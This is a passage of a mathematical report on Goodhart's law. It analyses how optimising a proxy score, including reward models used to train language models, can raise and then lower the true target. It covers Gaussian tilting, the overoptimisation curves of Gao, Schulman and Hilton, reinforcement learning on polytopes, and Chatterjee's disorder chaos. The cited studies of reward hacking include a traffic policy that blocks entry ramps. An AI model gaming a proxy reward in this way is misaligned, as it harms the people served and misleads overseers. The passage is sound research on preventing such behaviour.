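| | Mean proxy score | Mean target value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below √(2 ln N) | λ | ρλ | λ²/2 |
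| λ above √(2 ln N) | √(2 ln N) | ρ√(2 ln N) | ln N |

The target column uses the identity E[V] = ρE[U] from the first section. Beyond the freezing point, increasing λ hardly changes the mean scores or the divergence. Tilting can raise the mean target score to at most ρ√(2 ln N), which is also the target value obtained by simply picking the candidate with the highest proxy score.

The probability that two independent draws return the same candidate measures how concentrated the frozen distribution is. In a long list, this probability is negligible below λ_c and averages 1 − λ_c/λ above it, a standard result for the model, so at twice the critical λ two draws coincide half the time on average. The probability varies widely from one list to another, however long the lists are. The distribution concentrates on one candidate when that candidate's proxy value is well above the rest, and on a handful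 when several are close to the top.

The correlation ρ loses its meaning at this stage, because when two candidates hold nearly all the probability, the correlation between their proxy and target values is either +1 or −1. In a list of a million candidates with ρ = 0.8, the top two proxy scores differ by about 0.2 on average, while the independent parts of their target values differ by much more. So in about four lists out of ten, the candidate with the highest proxy score has the lower target value (own estimate). In those lists, the last stage of optimisation lowers the target value, although the average over all lists still rises slightly.

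Freezing also limits experiments. Soft best-of-n, a common way to approximate a tilted language model, draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λU). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's expected reward approaches that of the true tilted distribution at rate 1/n. But a pool of n responses cannot represent a tilt of more than ln n nats, so imitating an 8-nat tilt takes many more than e^8 ≈ 2,981 responses. Aouad and colleagues reweighted pools of 8,192 responses per prompt. If scores were normal, those pools would freeze at about λ = 4.2 in standardised units and 9 nats (own arithmetic), and stronger tilting would only have tested the top few responses.

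### When the target falls

In the Gaussian model the mean target value never falls as λ rises. A short calculation, which needs no assumption about the distribution beyond finite averages, shows what would make it fall (own derivation). The tilted mean of the target is

E_λ[V] = E₀[V exp(λU)] / E₀[exp(λU)].

Differentiating the quotient with respect to λ gives

dE_λ[V]/dλ = E_λ[UV] − E_λ[U] E_λ[V] = Cov_λ(U, V),

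where Cov_λ is the covariance under the tilted distribution. The target falls with further tilting exactly when this covariance is negative. Putting U in place of V gives dE_λ[U]/dλ = Var_λ(U). Dividing the two rates gives the change in target per unit of extra proxy score:

Cov_λ(U, V) / Var_λ(U).

This ratio is the regression slope of the target on the proxy, measured among the responses that the optimised model currently produces. The earlier test for continuing a search through a list used the same kind of slope. As λ increases, the KL divergence grows at rate λVar_λ(U), so the target gain per extra nat is the slope divided by λ.

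The correlation at typical points determines the covariance only at λ = 0. Suppose, for instance, that the target bends slightly at high proxy scores:

V = 0.8U − 0.1(U² − 1) + noise,

with U standard normal and independent noise that brings the variance of V to 1. The correlation is 0.8, as in the earlier example, and the bend accounts for only 2 per cent of the target's variance under P₀. Under tilting, U has mean λ and variance 1, so E_λ[U² − 1] = λ² and

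E_λ[V] = 0.8λ − 0.1λ², with Cov_λ(U, V) = 0.8 − 0.2λ.

The target peaks at λ = 4, where the KL divergence is 8 nats. The gain there is 1.6, half of what the Gaussian model gives. At 32 nats the gain falls to zero, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the starting one. The bend would be hard to detect in an ordinary sample from P₀.

### The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judge. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always marked the one with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between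 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the language model's responses.

They used two methods, best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. With d = √KL, the gold score R, measured from the starting model's average, followed

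R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

with separate values of α and β for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1000, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. It predicted the new scores well, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data. The coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single α served for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew.

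Under the Gaussian model, R(d) = √2 ρσ_V d, which is the first formula with α = √2 ρσ_V and β = 0. Both measured curves have a further term that lowers the gold score, which the Gaussian model lacks. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the shrinkage formula, under which the gold score always rises with the proxy. The measured gold score eventually fell, so either the error was not independent normal noise or something else caused the fall (see the section on learned reward models).

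Under tilting, the slightly bent target from the last subsection gives exactly the best-of-n formula, because substituting λ = √2 d turns 0.8λ − 0.1λ² into d(1.13 − 0.2d). A mild bend in the relation between proxy and target is enough to produce a curve of the measured shape, but this does not show that such a bend caused the decline in the experiment.

The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at small d. Its slope at d = 0 is infinite, while Mroueh's bound limits the slope to at most √2σ_V for sub-Gaussian scores. Gao and colleagues write that the formula probably fails near d = 0, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

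Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given gold score and to pass the peak. This may be partly because training also changes features of the responses unrelated to the score, which adds to the divergence without affecting the proxy or the target. If such changes used half of an 8-nat budget, the Gaussian gain at ρ = 0.8 would be 2.26 instead of 3.2 (own calculation). Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

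Adding a KL penalty to the reward during reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early. A 6-billion-parameter language model started with a higher gold score than a smaller model and gained less from optimisation, but both scores peaked at almost the same divergence. More training data for the proxy helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did barely better than chance.

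Gao and colleagues also used the second formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy along the way. If training proceeds in k rounds, each covering a distance d/k with a fresh proxy and the same coefficients, the total is

k · (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining would add βd ln k, reducing the downward term without changing α. This assumes, for simplicity, that distances add up across rounds and that the coefficients stay constant. Neither assumption was tested.

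### Later theory and tests

Mroueh derives an upper bound with the same shape as the best-of-n curve. It assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward and that a certain measure of the overestimate is at least δ times a KL divergence. The true gain is then at most √(2σ²·KL) − δ·KL′, where σ² describes the tails of the proxy and KL′ is the divergence that tilting by the true reward, with the same λ, would produce. Independent Gaussian error does not meet this assumption for any fixed δ, because its overestimation term, λVar(W)/2, grows only like the square root of the divergence (own calculation). The bound therefore shows how much overestimation would produce a decline, but not why the proxy would overestimate by that much.

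Aouad and colleagues (2026) ask how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, responses have independent normal true rewards with standard deviation σ, the training data contain M comparisons, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no method can gain more than

σ√(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first part is the bound derived above. The second part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any other responses. Some choice of comparisons and proxy achieves the bound up to a constant factor, so a developer should let the KL limit grow logarithmically with the amount of data.

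This theory explains why the true reward levels off as the budget grows, but not why it falls. The proxy is the average true reward given the data, so its expected score equals the expected true reward under every policy that uses only those data. A larger budget therefore cannot lower either. In their experiments, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They fitted how the highest gold score depends on M, but did not re-estimate the two curves in d.

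The evidence for the exact dependence on M is also weaker than the high R² values suggest. For the smallest proxy trained on noiseless comparisons, √(ln M) fitted with R² = 0.992 and ln M with R² = 0.990. When that proxy was trained on noisy comparisons, ln M fitted slightly better. The data clearly exclude growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √(ln M) from ln M only for the larger proxies. The gold scores were also skewed towards low values, rather than normally distributed, on the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined.

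Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, observed the decline with a newer kind of proxy, a language model that reads two stories and picks the better one. They trained story-writing models on these choices and rated the resulting stories with a fixed 32-billion-parameter gold judge, on a scale like chess ratings. When the proxy was a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before choosing, the writing model's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The ratings are reported by training step rather than KL divergence, so they confirm the rise and fall but do not test either formula.

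In the same experiments, accuracy at typical points proved that it can be a poor guide to the result of optimisation. At every size, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on pairs of human-written stories, but judges that gave their verdict directly led to the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Training the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised its accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent and led to a higher peak gold rating. At step 460, however, the writing model trained against the untrained judge had the higher gold rating, 542 against 501, so the better choice of judge depended on when the writing model's training stopped.

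## Random linear functions

In a list of independent candidates, the score of one says nothing about the score of another. Linear functions are at the opposite extreme, because d coefficients fix the value at every point. They also approximate any smooth score over a small enough region, such as the blades close to an existing design. Write

U(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d and V(x) = b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d,

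where every coefficient is standard normal, aᵢ and bᵢ have correlation ρ, and different coordinates are independent. Except where a source is named, the derivations and figures in this section are this report's own.

The covariance of U(x) and U(y) is x·y, the covariance of V(x) and V(y) is the same, and the covariance of V(x) and U(y) is ρ x·y. Proxy and target therefore share one covariance shape. Their variance at x is |x|², which need not be constant, but it changes in the same way for both functions. The decomposition from the first section carries over to the coefficients:

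b = ρa + √(1 − ρ²) c, with c independent of a.

The value retained is therefore exactly ρ in any region whose shape does not depend on the coefficients. The shape does affect the location shared and how the target changes on the way to the proxy's optimum.

### The sphere

Let x range over all vectors of length 1. The proxy a·x is greatest when x points along a, so p = a/|a|, and likewise t = b/|b|. The highest proxy score is |a|, which is close to √d, and the target there is

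V(p) = ρ|a| + √(1 − ρ²) c·p.

Since c is independent of p, c·p is a single standard normal variable, however large d is. With 85 coordinates, as for the turbine blade, and ρ = 0.9, the target averages about 8.3 at the proxy's optimum, while the target's own maximum averages about 9.2. The target's value at the proxy's optimum has a standard deviation of about 0.77 over random draws of both functions, and 0.44 once the proxy is known.

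The overlap of the two optima is

p·t = a·b / (|a||b|).

As d grows, a·b/d tends to ρ while |a|²/d and |b|²/d tend to 1, so the overlap tends to ρ. Its standard deviation is about (1 − ρ²)/√d, or 0.02 in the blade example. Even in a single draw, V(x) = |b|(x·t) for every x on the sphere, so the fraction of the best target value that a point achieves equals its overlap with the best point. For example, a point that achieves 90 per cent of the best value has overlap 0.9.

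### Vectors of ±1

Now suppose that each coordinate is a choice between two options, coded −1 and +1. The best choice for the proxy is pᵢ = sign(aᵢ), and for the target it is tᵢ = sign(bᵢ). *Sign-Full Random Projections* (2018), a paper on compressing data vectors, proves that E[sign(aᵢ)bᵢ] = ρ√(2/π), which is the expected target value per coordinate at the proxy's optimum. At the target's own optimum, this value is E|bᵢ| = √(2/π), so the ratio of the two is ρ.

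For the location, picture aᵢ and bᵢ as the components of one random plane vector along two fixed directions that are arccos ρ apart. The components have opposite signs when the line perpendicular to the random vector passes between the two directions, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Overlap on ±1 vectors is x·y/d, the share of coordinates that agree minus the share that disagree, and its expected value is therefore

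1 − (2/π) arccos ρ = (2/π) arcsin ρ.

This is Sheppard's formula, which the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) use to calculate how often a majority vote gives the same result despite random errors in the ballots.

| ρ | Value retained | Location shared, sphere in high dimension | Location shared, ±1 vectors | Coordinates that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 53% |
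| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 95% |

At ρ = 0.9, maximizing the proxy gives 14 per cent of the coordinates the wrong sign for the target, and the target loses 10 per cent of its maximum value. Each wrong sign lowers the target by 2|bᵢ|, so the loss would be 29 per cent if all the target coefficients were the same size. The loss is smaller because the proxy and target coefficients mostly differ in sign where they are small. At these coordinates, the target coefficients average about a third of their usual size.

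For weak proxies, the overlap between the proxy's optimum and the target's is roughly 0.64ρ. This approximation comes from the first term of the arcsine's power series, which *Max Cut with Small-Dimensional SDP Solutions* (2026) uses in its work on dividing a network's nodes into two groups. The overlap rises very steeply near ρ = 1. Raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one per cent to the value retained but cuts the number of wrong choices from 4.5 to 1.4 per cent.

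### Why there is one broad peak

The only local maximum of a linear function on the sphere is the global one. On ±1 vectors, switching any coordinate to the sign of its coefficient raises the score regardless of the other coordinates, so a search that changes one coordinate at a time reaches the optimum in at most d switches.

Nearly optimal points also lie near the best one. *Disorder Chaos and Multiple Valleys in Spin Glasses* (Chatterjee, 2009) contrasts this linear function on ±1 vectors with functions that have many separate peaks. A vector's score is the sum of |aᵢ| over the coordinates where it agrees with the best vector, minus the sum where it disagrees. A vector that disagrees on many coordinates cannot score close to the maximum, because too few of the coefficients are tiny. In high dimension, a vector within 1 per cent of the maximum must agree with the best one on at least 92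 per cent of the coordinates, and a vector within 0.1 per cent must agree on at least 97 per cent.

Chatterjee points out that this holds even though the scores at almost any two vectors are nearly independent. Two vectors picked at random agree on about half their coordinates, so their overlap is near zero. The value retained is ρ both here and for a list of 2^d independent candidates. But the location shared goes to zero in the list as d grows, while here it stays at 0.71 for ρ = 0.9. The highest score is about 0.80√d standard deviations for the linear function and 1.18√d for the list. The few highest-scoring vectors are close together, so we can infer little about them from the near-independence of typical pairs.

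Replacing a with a slightly different a′ moves the optimum only slightly, so linear functions show no disorder chaos (see the section on how far the best point moves).

### A disc on which the target overshoots

In a two-variable example, the target is x + y and the proxy is x, both maximized over the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. The target's best point is (1/√2, 1/√2), where its value is √2. The proxy's best point is (1, 0), where the target is 1, so maximizing the proxy gives 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the target's maximum. The correlation between x and x + y at random points of the disc is also 1/√2, as is the overlap (inner product) of the two best points.

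Suppose the search always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If it starts at the centre, it goes straight to (1, 0), and the target rises all the way. If it starts at (0, 0.8), it moves right until it meets the circle at (0.6, 0.8), and the target rises from 0.8 to 1.4. It can then increase x only by decreasing y, so it follows the circle past the target's best point to (1, 0), and the target falls from 1.41 to 1. Both searches end at the same point, but the target falls near the end of the second because that search started with a large y, which raises the target but not the proxy.

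When the search starts from a random point on a high-dimensional sphere, the target falls very little after its peak. The search follows a great circle to p, and in half of all draws the target peaks shortly before the end. With 85 coordinates and ρ = 0.9, the average fall in those draws is about 0.01, compared with a target value of 8.3.

### Flat faces

The search changes direction abruptly on a flat face, rather than gradually as it does on a round boundary. If a straight edge replaces the arc of the disc between (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), a search starting at (0, 0.4) moves right and meets the edge at (0.8, 0.4), where the target has risen from 0.4 to 1.2. The search then slides down the edge to (1, 0), and the target falls steadily to 1.

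The condition for a fall is simple. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions that raise the proxy and the target fastest, and let n be the unit vector that points straight out of the face. On reaching the face, the search loses the outward part of its motion and continues along u − (u·n)n. The target changes in proportion to

u·v − (u·n)(v·n),

which is negative when (u·n)(v·n) is larger than u·v. In the example, u·v is 0.71 and the product is 0.85. The target thus falls when proxy and target both push hard against the same face. Since v·n is at most 1, a fall requires u·n > u·v, which means that the proxy's direction must be closer to the outward direction than to the target's direction. A proxy at a small angle to the target seldom meets such a face.

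### Reinforcement learning as a linear problem

Karwowski et al. (2023) used this geometry to explain Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning. An agent moves between states by taking actions, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The vector η lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. If r lists the corresponding rewards, the expected total reward is η·r, which is linear in η. The achievable values of η form a polytope, a region with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S(A − 1) dimensions.

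The account in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* runs as follows:

1. The search starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. The true reward rises too if its own direction is less than 90 degrees away.
2. The search meets a face, which means that the probability of some action has dropped to zero. It continues along the face, and the true reward may go on rising or start to fall, depending on the condition above.
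3. At each further face the search turns again. Every turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance and brings another chance that the true reward will fall.
4. The search stops at a corner, where no direction inside the polytope raises the proxy.

To see how often this happens, the team sampled four kinds of environment: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. For each, they drew two random reward functions, took the first as the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases.

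This percentage depends on the range of proxies tested, which ran from almost identical to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. It also includes every fall, however small. In follow-up runs in an appendix of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, larger angles between the proxy and the true reward were associated with larger falls and earlier peaks. The number of states had no significant effect. In the run that varied the number of states most widely, the average fall was about 2 per cent of the range between the worst and best policies.

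### When to stop

The team also derived a rule for stopping before the true reward starts to fall. If the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ, and the search is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, then the true reward's direction is at most φ + θ from the direction of movement. Every true reward consistent with the bound still rises if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its value in the open interior. For ρ = cos θ = 0.9, the threshold is 44 per cent of the interior value.

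In the straight-edge example, θ is 45 degrees and the threshold is 71 per cent. The proxy's gain per unit of distance drops to 45 per cent at the edge, so the search stops at (0.8, 0.4), the best point on its path.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The loss was greatest in the grids with a cliff. In the environments with random transitions, the median loss was about 0.1 per cent. Some loss is unavoidable because the rule stops as soon as a single possible true reward would fall, even if most others would still rise. The rule also requires a bound on θ, and does not protect against falls if the real angle is larger.

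### Single falls and the positive average

For Gaussian coefficients, the expected target is ρ times the proxy score at every stage of the search, so on average the target rises whenever the proxy does. This may seem to conflict with a fall in a fifth of cases. To see why it does not, take any direction of movement e of length 1, and let s = a·e be the proxy's slope along it. The target's slope is

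ρs + √(1 − ρ²) c·e.

The search does not use c, so c·e is standard normal. The target's average slope is ρs, which is positive, but the target falls with probability Φ(−ρs/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the open interior with 85 coordinates, s is about 9.2 and the target almost never falls. After several faces have blocked the steepest directions, s is much smaller. At ρ = 0.9, the probability of a fall is 2 per cent for s = 1 and 42 per cent for s = 0.1.

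In the solid cube, each coordinate can take any value from −1 to 1. The search starts at the centre, and each coordinate moves at a speed proportional to its proxy coefficient until it reaches a face. The last coordinate to do so has a proxy coefficient close to zero, so moving it is almost as likely to lower the target as to raise it. The target is therefore falling when the search ends in nearly half of all draws, but the value retained is still ρ.

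The rewards that Karwowski's team sampled do not meet the conditions of the ρ identity. They were uniformly distributed rather than normal, and their averages were not zero, because final states always had positive rewards before the team set some values to zero, and most other states had negative ones. Even so, the average true reward cannot fall while the proxy rises if the proxy is an equal mixture of the true reward and the second reward function. Swapping the two functions leaves this proxy unchanged, so given the proxy, both have the same expected value. Any policy chosen by looking only at the proxy therefore has an expected true reward equal to its proxy reward. This is not guaranteed for other mixtures. When the proxy is the second reward function alone, the two functions share only the general preference for final states, and optimising the features specific to the proxy may lower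 even the average true reward. The experiment does not test the identity, because it measured how often the true reward fell, not its average over draws.

A more recent theorem separates the average from the worst case. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy under a starting policy. If G is the proxy gain, with both rewards standardised, the true gain is at least

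ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²),

where χ² is the starting policy's average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)². The first term is the Gaussian average. The second is the most that the part of the true reward uncorrelated with the proxy can take away, if it is as unfavourable as possible. For random Gaussian coefficients this part averages zero.

The average gain can be far above the lower bound. In the previous section's example of tilting by 8 nats with ρ = 0.8, the average gain is 3.2 standard deviations, but the lower bound is about −1,800. The bound stays above zero only up to about 0.9 nats. Liu and colleagues narrow the set of possible true rewards by assuming that they are linear in a few known features with non-negative weights. This improved the worst case within that set, but the advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from training.

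Some real proxies come closer to the worst case than to the average. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested five environments in which the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under a sensible starting policy. Unrestrained optimisation left the true reward below its starting level in all five. Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments already known for such failures, so the result doesn't show how common they are. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short total commuting time. The optimised cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. In the Gaussian model, the part of the target that the proxy misses is as likely to help as to harm, but in this simulation making cars wait raised the average speed, so the harm grew with the proxy score.

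## How far the best point moves in a general Gaussian field

The value retained is ρ for both linear functions and long lists of independent candidates, but the location shared goes to zero only for the lists. In a 2008 paper, Chatterjee connects this difference to the variance of the maximum, which measures how much the height of a field's highest point varies from one random draw to the next.

He takes a Gaussian field X with mean zero and an independent copy X′, and perturbs X to

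Xᵗ = e^(−t) X + √(1 − e^(−2t)) X′.

This is the shared-shape model from the first section, with X as the proxy, Xᵗ as the target and correlation ρ = e^(−t). A correlation of 0.9 means t = 0.105, and when ρ is close to 1, t is close to 1 − ρ.

Let I⁰ be the best point of X and Iᵗ the best point of Xᵗ. The letter t no longer stands for the target's best point. Let m be the expected maximum, v the variance of the maximum, and σ² the largest variance at a single point. The location shared is E[k(I⁰, Iᵗ)] / σ², where k is the covariance function as before.

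### Superconcentration and disorder chaos

The variance v never exceeds σ², as the first section noted. In many fields it is far smaller, and Chatterjee calls such fields superconcentrated. He calls a field chaotic if a small perturbation moves its best point to a drastically different one. Physicists speak of disorder chaos, because the perturbation acts on the random input, or disorder, of a system. "Far smaller" and "small" have no exact meaning for one field, so both definitions refer to a sequence of fields, for example with growing dimension n:

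- The sequence is superconcentrated if v/σ² tends to zero as n grows.
- The sequence shows disorder chaos if some perturbations tₙ tend to zero and E[k(I⁰, I^(tₙ))]/σ² tends to zero as well.

For a proxy, chaos means that its correlation with the target can approach 1 while the location shared approaches 0.

Chatterjee's main theorem is that a sequence of Gaussian fields is superconcentrated exactly when it shows disorder chaos. It assumes only that, with probability one, no two points have the same value. The theorem is useful because superconcentration concerns only the height of the maximum in a single field, which is often easier to study than the locations of the maxima in two fields.

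### The variance of the maximum is an average overlap

The theorem rests on an exact identity. Let τ be a random time with an exponential distribution of mean 1, independent of everything else. Then

v = E[k(I⁰, I^τ)].

The correlation e^(−τ) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives the identity a simpler form (own reformulation). For a field with variance 1 everywhere, let L(ρ) be the location shared at correlation ρ. Then

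v = ∫₀¹ L(ρ) dρ.

The variance of the maximum is thus the location shared, averaged over all correlations from 0 to 1.

Chatterjee proves the identity by differentiating with respect to t and integrating by parts. The following sketch reaches it by a more visual route (own argument). Consider the covariance between the two heights, max U and max V. At ρ = 0 the fields are independent and this covariance is zero. At ρ = 1 the fields are identical and it equals v. To see how fast it grows in between, split a small part off each field:

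U = A + √ε S and V = B + √ε S′,

where S and S′ have covariance function k and are independent of A and B. Suppose first that S and S′ are independent of each other, and call the correlation of U and V in that case ρ. Using the same S in both fields raises the correlation to ρ + ε and leaves the distribution of each field unchanged.

For small ε, adding √ε S to A hardly ever changes which point is best, so it changes the maximum by √ε times the value of S at A's best point. The same holds for adding √ε S′ to B. The two changes are uncorrelated if S and S′ are independent, but have covariance ε times k between the two best points if S and S′ are the same field. The covariance of the two maxima therefore grows at rate L(ρ) as ρ increases, and integrating this rate from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1 gives v.

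Chatterjee also proves that L(ρ) is never negative and never falls as ρ rises. U and V can be treated as two noisy copies of a hidden field, each with correlation √ρ to it. Given the hidden field, the best points of U and V are independent draws from the same distribution over points. The average covariance between two such draws cannot be negative, and it cannot fall when the copies become less noisy.

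### A limit on the location shared

Since L never falls, its average between ρ and 1 is at least L(ρ). The area under L on that stretch is therefore at least (1 − ρ)L(ρ), and the total area is v, so

L(ρ) ≤ v / (1 − ρ).

This is Chatterjee's bound E[k(I⁰, Iᵗ)] ≤ v / (1 − e^(−t)) for σ² = 1. Bounding L by 1 above ρ and by L(ρ) below it gives an inequality in the other direction:

v ≤ (1 − ρ) + ρL(ρ).

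The two inequalities together prove the theorem. If v is small, setting 1 − ρ = √v in the first inequality gives L(ρ) ≤ √v. For example, when v = 0.01, a proxy with correlation ρ = 0.9 has L(ρ) ≤ 0.1. Conversely, if L(ρ) is close to zero at some ρ close to 1, both terms on the right of the second inequality are small, so v is small.

The solved cases provide a check. I calculated all figures in the table for fields with variance 1, and "none" means the bound is above 1 and so excludes nothing.

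| Field | v | L(0.5) | Bound on L(0.5) | L(0.9) | Bound on L(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sphere in high dimension | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | none |
| Linear, ±1 vectors (scaled to variance 1) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.71 | none |
| List of a million | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.12 | about 0.2 | 0.6 |

On the sphere, the maximum is the length of a random normal vector, whose variance approaches ½ as d grows. The overlap is ρ, and its average over ρ from 0 to 1 is ½, matching the identity. On ±1 vectors, the variance of the maximum is 1 − 2/π, which equals the average of the overlap (2/π) arcsin ρ over the same range. Neither variance shrinks with dimension, so neither field is chaotic. By the second inequality, the location shared on the sphere at ρ = 0.9 is at least 0.44.

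For N independent values, v is close to π²/(12 ln N). This tends to zero as N grows, so a list of independent values is chaotic. The decrease is slow, and v is still about 0.04 when N is a billion.

The upper bound is loose for a list, and Chatterjee has a sharper tool. It comes from hypercontractivity, a property of Gaussian noise that limits how often a rare event can happen in two correlated fields at once. If an event has probability q in one field, it happens in both with probability at most q^(2/(1+ρ)). Apply this to the event that a particular candidate is best, which has probability 1/N, and add up over all N candidates. The probability of a shared winner is then at most

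N · N^(−2/(1+ρ)) = N^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)).

The section on lists gives the same expression as a rough approximation for large N. Hypercontractivity shows that it is also an upper bound for every N, though the substitution that leads to this bound is this report's own.

### Four fields in which the best point moves

Chatterjee applies the theory to several fields in which nobody can directly calculate the location shared. In the table, C is a constant that varies by row, and he does not compute it. The last column follows from the bound v/(1 − ρ), scaled by σ².

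| Field | What the overlap measures | Bound on v/σ² | Bound on location shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed polymer of length n | Share of grid points in common | C / ln n | C / ((1 − ρ) ln n) |
| Top eigenvector of an n × n matrix | Squared inner product | C / n^(1/3) | C / ((1 − ρ) n^(1/3)) |
| NK fitness landscape | Share of gene blocks that agree | C / K | C / ((1 − ρ) K) |
| Euclidean region with room for N separated points | Correlation of the field between the two points | C / ln N | C / ((1 − ρ) ln N) |

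A **directed polymer** is a path of n points on a square grid that steps only right or up. Each grid point has an independent normal value, and a path's score is the sum of the values along it. The covariance of two paths' scores is the number of points they share. To use hypercontractivity, Chatterjee needed a bound showing that no single grid point is likely to lie on the best path, but no usable one existed. He avoided needing this bound by averaging the maximum over about √n nearby starting points, a technique that Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm had used on a related model.

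The technique improves the ordinary variance bound by only a logarithmic factor. In one version of the theorem, when t is at least 1/√(ln n), the overlap between the old and new best points is at most C/√(ln n). Chatterjee remarks that √(ln n) grows too slowly to matter in practice, even for n as large as Avogadro's number. For that n, √(ln n) is only 7.4 (own arithmetic), so a large C could cancel the whole effect.

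The slow rate turned out to be a limitation of the proof. *Stability and chaos in dynamical last passage percolation* (Ganguly and Hammond, 2020) studies a version of the model in which paths run through continuous random noise. There, the maximum has variance of about n^(2/3), while a single path has variance of order n. If the best paths before and after a perturbation shared most of their length for all perturbation sizes up to t, the variance identity would make the variance of the maximum at least about nt, so t cannot be much larger than n^(−1/3). Beyond that scale, the overlap is a vanishing fraction of n.

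Proving that the best path is stable below this scale took much more work. Ganguly and Hammond start with the best path after the perturbation and construct a path that follows nearly the same route and scores nearly as well in the original noise. They conclude that for t much smaller than n^(−1/3), the best paths before and after the perturbation almost certainly share at least a fixed fraction of their length.

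This rate matters at ordinary sizes. For n = 1000, the critical t is about 0.1, or a correlation of about 0.9. Ganguly and Hammond illustrate it with a simulation of a related model that replaces grid values at random times. In the simulation, the best path overlaps heavily with the original best path at a correlation of 0.93, but little at 0.74.

**The top eigenvector.** Let the score of a unit vector x be x*Ax, where A is a random Hermitian matrix with Gaussian entries and x* is the conjugate transpose of x. The highest score is A's largest eigenvalue, and the best point is the corresponding eigenvector. Earlier work in random matrix theory showed that the variance of the largest eigenvalue is at most of order n^(−1/3), which gives the bound in the table. The location shared therefore tends to zero for every ρ below 1, unlike with a linear score.

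Bordenave, Lugosi and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Noise sensitivity of the top eigenvector of a Wigner matrix*, found that the critical scale is sharp up to a factor smaller than any power of N. They studied real symmetric N × N matrices whose entries need not be Gaussian, and replaced k randomly chosen entries instead of perturbing all of them slightly. The top eigenvector hardly moves if k is well below N^(5/3), and becomes almost orthogonal to the original if k is well above it. Their heuristic explanation is that replacing k entries shifts the largest eigenvalue by about √k/N, which equals its gap to the second-largest eigenvalue, about N^(−1/6), when k = N^(5/3).

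A symmetric matrix has about N²/2 independent entries, so the critical number, N^(5/3), is a fraction of order N^(−1/3), which matches Chatterjee's scale for t. For N = 1000, N^(5/3) is 100,000 of about 500,000 entries, but the theorem gives only the order of magnitude. Bordenave and colleagues expected similar thresholds for the other eigenvectors. *Generalized noise sensitivity of eigenvectors* (2026) covers all eigenvectors and allows matrix entries with unequal variances.

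Kauffman and Levin introduced the **NK landscape**, a model of evolution in which a genome has N genes with two variants each. The fitness contribution of a gene depends on its own variant and those of its K neighbours, and each combination of variants has an independent normal value. With K = 0 the genes contribute separately, much as in a linear function of ±1 vectors. With K = N − 1 the fitness values of different genomes are independent, as in a list. Chaos appears as K grows, by the variance bound C/K. The expected maximum lies between 0.56N and 1.18N for every K, so K affects the overlap between the proxy's and target's best genomes far more than it affects the height of the maximum.

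Two genomes can have a low overlap here and still share most of their genes, because the covariance counts only blocks of K + 1 neighbouring genes that agree completely. For example, if K = 50 and two genomes differ at a random 5 per cent of their genes, only about 7 per cent of the blocks agree (own calculation), so the overlap is about 0.07. An engineer who wants to know whether two blades look alike would need to compare their shapes as well as their overlap.

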